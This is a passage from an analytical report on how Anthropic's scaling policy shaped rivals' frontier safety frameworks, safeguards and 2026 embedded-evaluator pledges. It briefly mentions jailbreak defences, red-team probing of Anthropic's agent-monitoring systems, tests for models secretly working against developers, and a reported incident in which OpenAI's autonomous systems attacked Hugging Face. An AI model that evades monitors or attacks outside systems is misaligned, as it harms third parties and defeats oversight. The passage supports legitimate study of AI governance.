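Six of the seven newcomers published in February 2025. METR dates its online list of policies to 8 February, two days before the Paris summit, and the list's summary includes Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR may have added some of those companies later, since its linked copy of Amazon's framework has a file name suggesting a final version from 9 February, and its copy of xAI's draft is dated 20 February. The file name of Cohere's framework is also dated February 2025. Nvidia had published by March, when METR counted twelve companies with frameworks.

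Companies that already had frameworks also published documents for the Paris summit. Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report on 7 February and promised an update to its Preparedness Framework. It published the update in April, and could wait until then because its 2023 framework already fulfilled the promise to publish one.

The total depends on what counts as a framework. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both out because neither is a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, although it acknowledges that both companies were responding to the Seoul commitments. Including them would raise the total from twelve to fourteen. A stricter definition would require capability thresholds, the "if" in an if-then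 commitment. In March 2025 METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia.

### Signatories that published nothing

Six of the twenty signatories had still not published a safety framework when METR listed them in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's count also excluded IBM and Samsung, bringing the total left out to eight.

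The companies that did not publish a framework had the same deadline as the others and could read the same early frameworks. A public promise and the example of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were therefore not enough to make every company publish. The commitments carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

Inflection responded to three rounds of government requests without producing a framework. It was one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023. It described its policies at Britain's request that October, and then signed the commitments at Seoul.

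### Chinese developers

Three of the six (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) are Chinese. No Chinese company is among METR's twelve. Chinese developers have made safety promises, but mostly to domestic organisations and in a different form.

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them after, and fix problems promptly. A revised version in July 2025 added the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it. The commitments are general and do not tie particular safeguards to particular levels of capability.

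The nearest Chinese equivalent to the RSP came from outside the large companies. Also in July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as an example for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger protections and more oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

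Like METR's proposal, the Shanghai framework offers other developers a structure to copy. Anthropic was an early adopter of METR's proposal, but the Shanghai framework had no early adopter among China's big commercial developers. In 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still urged regulators to make frameworks compulsory. This fits the view that a prominent first adopter matters.

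The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Chinese companies also faced different rules. Since August 2023, China has required many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mainly concerns content, discrimination and reliability. A developer that must satisfy this regulator has less reason to write a separate public policy on catastrophic risk. Companies without a framework may also still test their models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results.

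### Adoption after Paris

The number of adopters barely changed after the Paris deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies that December, and METR still counted twelve in the web edition of its comparison in mid-2026.

Companies that already had frameworks revised them more often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's RSP from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more starting with the February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. OpenAI's additional document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the definitions in California's law and the EU AI Act. By late 2026 the main pressure on these companies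 to publish was therefore legal.

### What timing shows about each group

OpenAI and Google DeepMind started work before the Seoul commitments, so those commitments can't be why they started. Imitation of Anthropic, advice from METR, the British request, and plans the companies already had all remain possible reasons. OpenAI released its beta long enough after the RSP to have imitated it, but its October announcement was tied to the British summit.

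Seven companies made the White House commitments and then answered a request from the British government in October 2023. Anthropic already had a framework by then. OpenAI published one within two months and Google DeepMind within seven. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took more than fifteen months, and Inflection had published none two years later. Because all seven faced the same government requests, those requests alone cannot explain why the timing differed so much.

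Microsoft is the most informative comparison with OpenAI because the two companies shared the Deployment Safety Board, and so had the same early experience of reviewing models that crossed a threshold. Microsoft still published its framework fourteen months after OpenAI did. Government requests and experience with these reviews were evidently not enough to make a company publish in 2023.

Anthropic's example may have set OpenAI apart, since the two companies competed directly to build the most capable models. But METR had written its proposal mainly for frontier developers, so its advice would produce the same pattern. OpenAI may also have felt more responsible for severe risks because it was training the models that might create them. The comparison makes government pressure alone a poor explanation for the early adopters, but the other three explanations remain about equally plausible.

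Timing is much stronger evidence about the later wave. When the Paris summit opened, the RSP had been public for almost seventeen months, so any company that wanted to copy it had had plenty of time. Most waited until the summit deadline, and adoption then stopped. One would expect this clustering from a deadline, but not from imitation alone.

Some of these companies may have planned a framework anyway and signed at Seoul because the promise would add little to what they had to do. In that case, the deadline affected when they published more than whether they did. The eight signatories outside METR's count show that signing did not guarantee a framework, but the dates don't show which of the others would have written one without the promise.

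Anthropic could also have influenced the later frameworks through the Seoul commitments. Three leading companies already had frameworks when governments asked for them, which made the request easier to accept. METR had hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would serve as practice for wider rules. But Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and had published its own paper listing practices seven months earlier, so its officials could have introduced the idea themselves. The wording of the commitments can help show which source influenced them, because the British paper is built around "risk thresholds" and the RSP around dangerous capabilities.

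## How similar the frameworks are and where the shared content came from

Most of the twelve frameworks contain the same parts, but the promises in those parts range from detailed to almost empty. The common structure is weak evidence that companies copied Anthropic, because any company that followed the Seoul commitments would have written something similar. A few odd details, such as a damage figure and a rule for when to retest a model, are better evidence of copying, and they suggest that companies copied from several rivals, including Anthropic.

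### The elements METR counted

METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, when it listed nine elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks shared. It looked for the same elements in nine newer frameworks in March 2025 and repeated the count that December.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
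| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests of full capabilities | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Schedule for tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
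| Procedure for updates | 12 | 12 | None |

Nvidia and xAI account for most of the increase. METR newly credited both with accountability, Nvidia with conditions for halting development, and xAI with conditions for halting deployment. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, which may explain its gains. The total for testing schedules stayed at nine because METR stopped crediting xAI with one and began crediting Meta with one.

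These counts include an element no matter how weak it is. For Nvidia's conditions for halting development, METR quotes only the phrase "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR also built its list of elements from the first three frameworks, so the counts measure how closely later frameworks resemble those three and leave out anything the later ones added.

Other comparisons describe a similar pattern. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford analysis, compared the frameworks with risk management standards. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, it found that the frameworks share a high-level structure but differ in terminology and detail. It also found that they generally don't refer to the wider literature on risk management. Airlines, banks and nuclear operators have decades of written guidance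 on severe risks. AI companies working independently would probably have used some of it, so the lack of references suggests they relied on each other or on the same few advisers.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) brings together advice from companies, governments and researchers on writing a framework. It groups the emerging practices into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. It appeared on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit, which was too late to shape most of the frameworks due there, but companies could use it for later revisions.

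### How much the companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the strength of the frameworks' commitments. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. "We will" earned a higher score than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

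Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

The companies scored lowest in fundamental areas. Nine scored zero for processes to find kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

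SaferAI describes its benchmark as aspirational, so low scores don't show that the frameworks are poor by the standards of a young industry. The scores also depend on what a rater values. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked beyond the frameworks. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. It assessed Anthropic's RSP as it stood before the 2026 rewrite.

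SaferAI's scores differ most clearly from METR's counts on security. METR credits xAI with protecting model weights because xAI states that it has "appropriate information security standards". SaferAI gave xAI's security measures 0% because xAI does not explain what those standards involve. Amazon scored 74% on the same measures after describing its encryption and access controls over nearly three pages.

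Promises to stop vary just as much. In the version that METR compared, Anthropic would pause training of a model at least as capable as one requiring ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Microsoft would pause both development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. Amazon promises only to withhold the model from release. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which METR does not count as a condition for halting development. SaferAI nevertheless gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Two specialist groups read the same promise very differently, so the company has a lot of room to interpret it too.

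SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Companies could therefore have written much stronger frameworks by copying what rivals had already published, but they mostly chose not to.

This is clearest in governance, where the possible score is 75% and the median is 20%. Anthropic's policy names an executive responsible for carrying it out, while eight companies scored zero on whether they have such an officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, and SaferAI found no other framework with that promise. Even if the RSP started a "race to the top", these provisions did not spread.

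The leading developers did not copy smaller companies much either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored best. G42, for example, was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from such provisions, but notes that strong promises may be easier to make for companies under less pressure to carry them out.

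### Where the frameworks diverge

Anthropic's most recognisable idea was its system of numbered safety levels. G42 also uses numbered levels, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind each built a different system. Anthropic has since given the levels less prominence, moving its notes on them to an appendix in the April 2026 version of its framework.

Most companies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on which other risks to include. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main categories in 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation the same year. Most frameworks with capability thresholds have one for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as an area for further investigation. Cohere excludes radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks because it considers the research on them immature.

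Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, then describes threat scenarios that could produce each one and tests whether a model has the abilities those scenarios require. A model that significantly helps with a scenario is "high" risk, and Meta will not release it. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the model is "critical" and Meta will stop developing it.

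This approach ties a technical ability to an actual disaster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, many frameworks leave that link unstated. The approach also makes the highest threshold depend on what other tools can do. SaferAI ranked Meta first for modelling how risks lead to harm, but gave it 10% for defining the "moderate" level of risk that its safeguards must achieve.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies also differ in how often they test and how much margin they leave below a threshold. xAI, for instance, requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

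### Tracing ten shared elements

Finding where each shared element first appeared helps distinguish copying from common causes. The main possible sources are the first RSP, METR's proposal, the British government's "Emerging processes" paper, OpenAI's beta framework and the Seoul commitments. A match is good evidence of copying between companies only if the element is distinctive and no government had already asked for it. The table is ordered by publication date, so the RSP comes just before METR's proposal, even though METR's team influenced the RSP.

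| Shared element | First appears in | Also appears in | Evidence of copying between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for model weights | White House commitments, July 2023 | All five texts | None |
| Tests for biological, cyber and self-replication dangers | White House commitments | The RSP, METR's proposal, OpenAI's beta | None |
| Safeguards set in advance for each threshold | First RSP | The four other texts | Weak |
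| Readiness to pause if safeguards fall behind | First RSP | The four other texts | Weak |
| Internal accountability for following the policy | First RSP | The four other texts | Weak |
| Thresholds for the amount of risk, rather than for abilities | British paper | Seoul commitments | None |
| Retesting after a set increase in computing power | First RSP | OpenAI's beta, then Google DeepMind | Moderate |
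| Severe harm defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | First RSP | OpenAI's beta | Fairly strong |
| One risk grade that blocks release and a higher one that stops development | OpenAI's beta | Meta's framework | Moderate, but from OpenAI |
| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | RSP of October 2024 | OpenAI's 2025 revision | Moderate |

The first three elements that appear in the RSP are the core of an if-then commitment. We can't tell from them who influenced a rival, because METR was promoting the same three and governments repeated them within weeks. For companies that published in 2025, the Seoul commitments alone would explain all three.

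The form of the thresholds is more informative. The British paper asked for limits on risk, which a company could state as a probability. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares the British guidance with Anthropic's policy, tentatively proposed defining Anthropic's safety levels this way. It gave 0.01% a year as one possible limit for level 4 and a limit a hundred times lower for level 3. SaferAI found no company that states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. Most companies set thresholds for capabilities instead, as METR and Anthropic had proposed. This is inconclusive evidence that they followed METR and Anthropic rather than the British government, because the government had also mentioned dangerous capabilities and the Seoul commitments let companies choose how to define their thresholds.

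The closest match between Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks is how large a harm they treat as catastrophic. In September 2023 Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Three months later OpenAI's beta framework also used hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and the 2025 revision added the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Nothing about AI makes these figures the obvious choice, and xAI chose more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion. METR's main proposal contains no such sum, and Anthropic's RSP predates the British paper. The match makes copying more likely but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI may have taken the figure from an unpublished draft or a conversation with an adviser.

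OpenAI's 2025 revision also requires a "Capabilities Report" and a "Safeguards Report" for models that may cross a threshold. Anthropic had introduced a "Capability Report" and a "Safeguards Report" six months earlier. The words are ordinary, but both companies pair the reports in the same order and use them for much the same purpose.

### Copying from several companies

Several frameworks have similar rules for when to retest models. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes testing models that reach four times the computing power of the last one tested, and retesting the company's best model every three months. OpenAI's beta framework called for tests after a twofold increase in computing power. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Naver then promised tests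 every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

Naver probably took its rule from Google DeepMind, since the two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same two numbers independently. Google DeepMind had cited the RSP among its sources and may have adapted its own rule from Anthropic's. If so, part of Anthropic's policy reached Naver, a Korean company, through a rival, with one number changed.

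Microsoft's framework combines details from all three early adopters. Its four risk grades, from low to critical, match those in OpenAI's beta framework, and like OpenAI, Microsoft wants risk to be no higher than "medium" after safeguards. Its top threshold for autonomy is a model that can do all the work of AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs", a phrase from Google DeepMind's first framework. Like Anthropic's 2024 revision, it calls for checks every six months for improvements made after training. Microsoft and Anthropic both use the word "extrapolate" when explaining how to allow for an attacker's resources.

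Microsoft had worked with OpenAI on release reviews since 2021, so the risk grades may come from that shared work. The phrase from Google DeepMind is more likely to have been copied, directly or through someone else's draft. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is also closer to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" than to anything in the RSP.

Anthropic may also have borrowed from Magic, a smaller company. Magic's mid-2024 policy describes a model that causes "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's October 2024 revision added a threshold for a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The first RSP's definition of a level 3 model had nothing comparable. The order of publication suggests that Anthropic borrowed the phrase, but both companies could have taken it from METR or another adviser.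 Magic may also have edited its web page after first publishing it, so its wording may not have come first.

Anthropic wanted other companies to use its safety framework. In its reply to the British government, it wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and when it revised the framework in 2024, it made "exportable" one of its three principles for governing risk. Rivals borrowed from the framework, but they changed what they borrowed and mixed it with material from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

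### Shared advisers, templates and the Frontier Model Forum

Matching text is weaker evidence of copying when the same people helped with both documents. G42 promises to seek outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments", the exact phrase Anthropic uses in a similar promise. SaferAI's staff, who knew the other frameworks well, contributed to G42's and could have brought in the phrase. In that case, Anthropic's RSP influenced G42 through an adviser.

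Templates create the same difficulty. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* gives companies with less capable models a ready-made policy that uses simple tests to determine when stricter measures begin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own list of common elements. METR released it into the public domain, so a company can copy it without acknowledgement. It came too late to shape the original twelve frameworks but early enough to shape revisions. If a company uses it, METR will find elements it supplied itself when it next compares frameworks.

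The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives large developers a place to agree directly on what their frameworks contain. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft therefore prepared their frameworks while in the Forum with the three companies that already had frameworks. The Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) described "an emerging consensus" on what a framework is for and what it should contain, although only a handful of companies had published one. The Forum's later series, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, covers how developers choose which risks to include and where to set thresholds. In its framework, Microsoft says it will use the Forum to share and adopt best practices.

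METR's December counts fit the idea that Forum membership mattered. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together have 26 of a possible 27 elements. The only one missing is conditions for halting development, which Amazon lacks. The six companies outside the Forum have 36 of a possible 54. Size is another possible explanation, since the three members are very large companies with more staff to write policies. G42 has all nine elements without being a member, so a company could also include all nine with help from an adviser.

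The Forum may have spread Anthropic's ideas, but it gave OpenAI, Google and Microsoft the same opportunity to spread theirs. Members could also discuss drafts before publishing them, so the first company to publish a phrase may not have thought of it.

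## Whether rivals changed their testing and safeguards

Rivals could follow Anthropic's example on safeguards only if the RSP had changed something at Anthropic. Karnofsky thinks the clearest change was in how well the company's models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would have weaker protection against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons.

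### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's programs for screening prompts and answers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The executive in charge of the policy then met regularly with people across the company and had input into decisions that could weaken the protection. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report on why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Since then, when staff have considered loosening a classifier or exempting a customer, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to that report.

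Karnofsky thinks staff responded mainly because leadership had publicly backed a goal, and anyone who put it at risk would meet resistance. He doesn't think the threat of a pause had much effect. He has a reason to favor this view, since the rewrite he led dropped the commitment to pause and kept the public goals, but he also saw the work from the inside.

Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some believed the company had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably meet even without its limits on outgoing data. The policy did get Anthropic to spend more on security.

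METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the text of their safety policies, and the text to improve their behavior. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do something good in the spirit of their policies, and the others to match the parts that outsiders can see. If he is right, filters against biological misuse should spread faster than protections for model weights, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

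### Safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic doesn't name the companies it credits with building similar classifiers, or say why they built them. All of its main American rivals dealt with biological risk in some way during 2025.

| Company | Model and date | Stated reason | Main safeguard | Sign that a rival mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3 | Classifiers for prompts and answers, and tighter security for weights | None, since it acted first |
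| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precaution, without definitive evidence of danger | Automated monitoring of conversations, and action against accounts | The same precautionary step, eight weeks later |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | The model reached an alert threshold for CBRN | Extra precautionary protections | Little, since the threshold was its own |
| xAI | Grok 4, documented in August 2025 | Its own risk policy | Filters for biological and chemical requests | Similar filters, after its rivals had them |
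| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Its tests did not lead it to withhold the model | Testing before release, and optional filters for developers | None |

OpenAI's own tests had suggested that its models were nearing its High threshold before Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. In February, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices recreate known biological threats. In April it launched o3 and o4-mini with a monitor for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and in June it said it expected upcoming models to reach the threshold. Anthropic's activation therefore can't have started this work.

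Anthropic's research might have influenced the design of OpenAI's monitor. Anthropic published its work on Constitutional Classifiers in early February, about ten weeks before the monitor launched, so OpenAI's engineers could have read it. But internet companies had been using classifiers to screen content for years, so OpenAI's decision to use one with a risky model is only weak evidence that it copied Anthropic.

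OpenAI's decision to act without proof is slightly more suggestive of Anthropic's influence. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it treated the model as High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had already made nearly the same decision about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had also shown that a company could impose these safeguards and still sell the model, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue for waiting.

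OpenAI might well have done the same without that example. Both companies define their thresholds in similar terms, based on how much a model helps people with limited training. Their models were improving at about the same pace, and the tests available to both could no longer rule out danger. Two cautious companies in that position would reach the same decision within a few months of each other, even without watching each other.

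Google DeepMind's step also fits this explanation, since Deep Think reached one of the company's own alert thresholds. The company has since made such checks routine. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the company's CBRN thresholds, a section on outside testing, and tests of how well the model's chemical and biological safeguards resist jailbreaks.

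xAI is a better candidate for imitation because it acted last and its filters resemble those its rivals already had. But it had promised a finished risk policy months earlier, and it published the description of its filters in the same month as that policy. It may simply have been catching up with its own plans.

The safeguards a company can borrow from a rival depend on how it distributes its models, whatever its framework says. Meta could not copy Anthropic's approach without changing how it released models, because anyone could download the weights of Llama 4 and run the model without filters. OpenAI had the same problem in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. Before the release, OpenAI used training to make a copy as dangerous in biology as it could, and concluded that even this copy did not reach the High capability threshold in its framework. METR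 later published a summary of its review of that method.

Based on this sequence, Anthropic deserves some credit for showing that a company could act despite uncertainty, and perhaps for part of the design. The sequence is weaker evidence that rivals would have ignored biological risk without the RSP.

### How companies scored on their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers more companies and more kinds of safeguard. It scores the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments to the US government. Six are the practices that Britain later listed, including red-teaming, in which companies attack their own models to find dangers, and protecting model weights. The other two are reporting publicly on their models and using AI to help with major social problems.

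The researchers turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which meant 480 decisions across the 16 companies. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team discussed each disagreement until it was resolved.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

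Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated material, but many earned those points because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. They averaged 64% for public reporting and only 35% for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed they had tested for every danger on the government's list. They were also the only ones to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because each had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine its models.

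The weakest result was for protecting model weights. The study gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero but the results table gives full marks. On either figure, most companies showed no evidence that they had kept this promise.

Some companies may protect their model weights well but say little about it because a detailed description could help an attacker. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for weight security. The others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

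Although the researchers weren't testing frontier safety frameworks, their cut-off date allows a rough comparison. Only three of the 16 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published a framework by the end of 2024, and they took the top three places. But Microsoft, which published its framework in February 2025, finished only one indicator behind Google. On model weights, Microsoft scored 67%, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google scored 33%. If frameworks were already changing how companies behaved, one would expect a wider gap between Google and Microsoft.

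### Why early signatories and Forum members scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. These differences alone do not show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies behave better.

These are almost the same finding, because six of the seven early signatories are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed later, so the early group's lead comes entirely from the Forum members.

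Those six may have scored well for reasons that came before either step. The government approached the leading developers first, and these companies already had security teams, programs that pay people for finding bugs, and staff to write public reports. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. This would be a selection effect, in which companies that join a group already differ from those that don't.

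Forum membership also raises the score directly. One indicator is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded that point largely for belonging to the Forum. The effect is small, at one point out of 30, but it does not depend on whether a company's models are safer.

The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show how much any company changed. A company can earn full marks for something it was already doing. OpenAI says its support for outside testing began with GPT-4, before the commitments existed.

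### Late and missing safety reports

By the end of 2024, only five of the 16 companies in the White House commitments study had published safety evaluations of their main models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All 16 had described what those models could do, and the researchers note that companies have a commercial reason to advertise capabilities. If Karnofsky's newer theory is right, though, rivals should have caught up fastest on publishing test results, because it takes much less work than building a new safeguard and outsiders can easily see whether a company has done it.

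In 2025, companies with frameworks still released models without timely safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, calling the release experimental, and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August.

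A late report leaves users and governments unable to check, when the model comes out, whether the company kept its promises, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests. In all three cases the company itself also decided whether the release needed a report and when to publish it.

Pressure from rivals may have influenced xAI. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for releasing Grok 4 without safety documentation, and xAI published some the following month. Its risk policy was already overdue, so the criticism may only have made it publish sooner. The other two cases are evidence against a simple "race to the top". Anthropic published a long system card and its safeguards report on the day it released Claude Opus 4, and had published reports with earlier models. Google and OpenAI could see that practice and had the staff to match it, but they did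 so only for some releases.

### A faster case: assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This time the pledges came close together and shared distinctive wording, so it is easier to see who might have influenced whom.

In a September essay, Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether each company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

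Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge as Anthropic on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his pledge, which also used the phrase "employee-like access", as a response to Anthropic's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

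OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

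### Imitation, shared pressure or METR's idea

Altman's pledge appears to imitate Amodei's, since it came less than two weeks later and used the same unusual phrase. A company responding only to government would be more likely to promise an audit.

Recent incidents also put pressure on both companies. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman made his promise after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These events gave companies a specific reason to let evaluators inside. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

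The shock of the attack can explain why OpenAI needed to act, but it explains the timing of Altman's pledge less well. The attack was in the news by the start of August, and Altman made his pledge in mid-September, just after Anthropic's.

Government pressure came later still. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess each company's safety controls, but not for embedding one in the company. Altman had made his pledge seventeen days earlier. Officials may have been discussing the accord with companies before then, so it could have influenced him, but the idea of employee-like access probably came from somewhere else.

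The accord better explains what OpenAI did in November. According to Mowshowitz, the company presented its programme as a way to keep its promises under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic had credited both its own pledge and the accord.

METR might have given Anthropic and OpenAI the idea for their pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he meant. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so the new arrangement extended existing work. But OpenAI had worked with METR for months without making a public pledge, and Altman made his only after Amodei did.

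On this evidence, Altman's pledge is a stronger case of one company following another than anything in the biological safeguards sequence. Anthropic's earlier commitment probably determined when he made the pledge and how he worded it. The incidents made it worth making, and METR had already shown that companies could open their internal systems to outsiders. Frontier safety frameworks played little part, because Anthropic made its commitment in an essay by its chief executive.

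### What OpenAI copied

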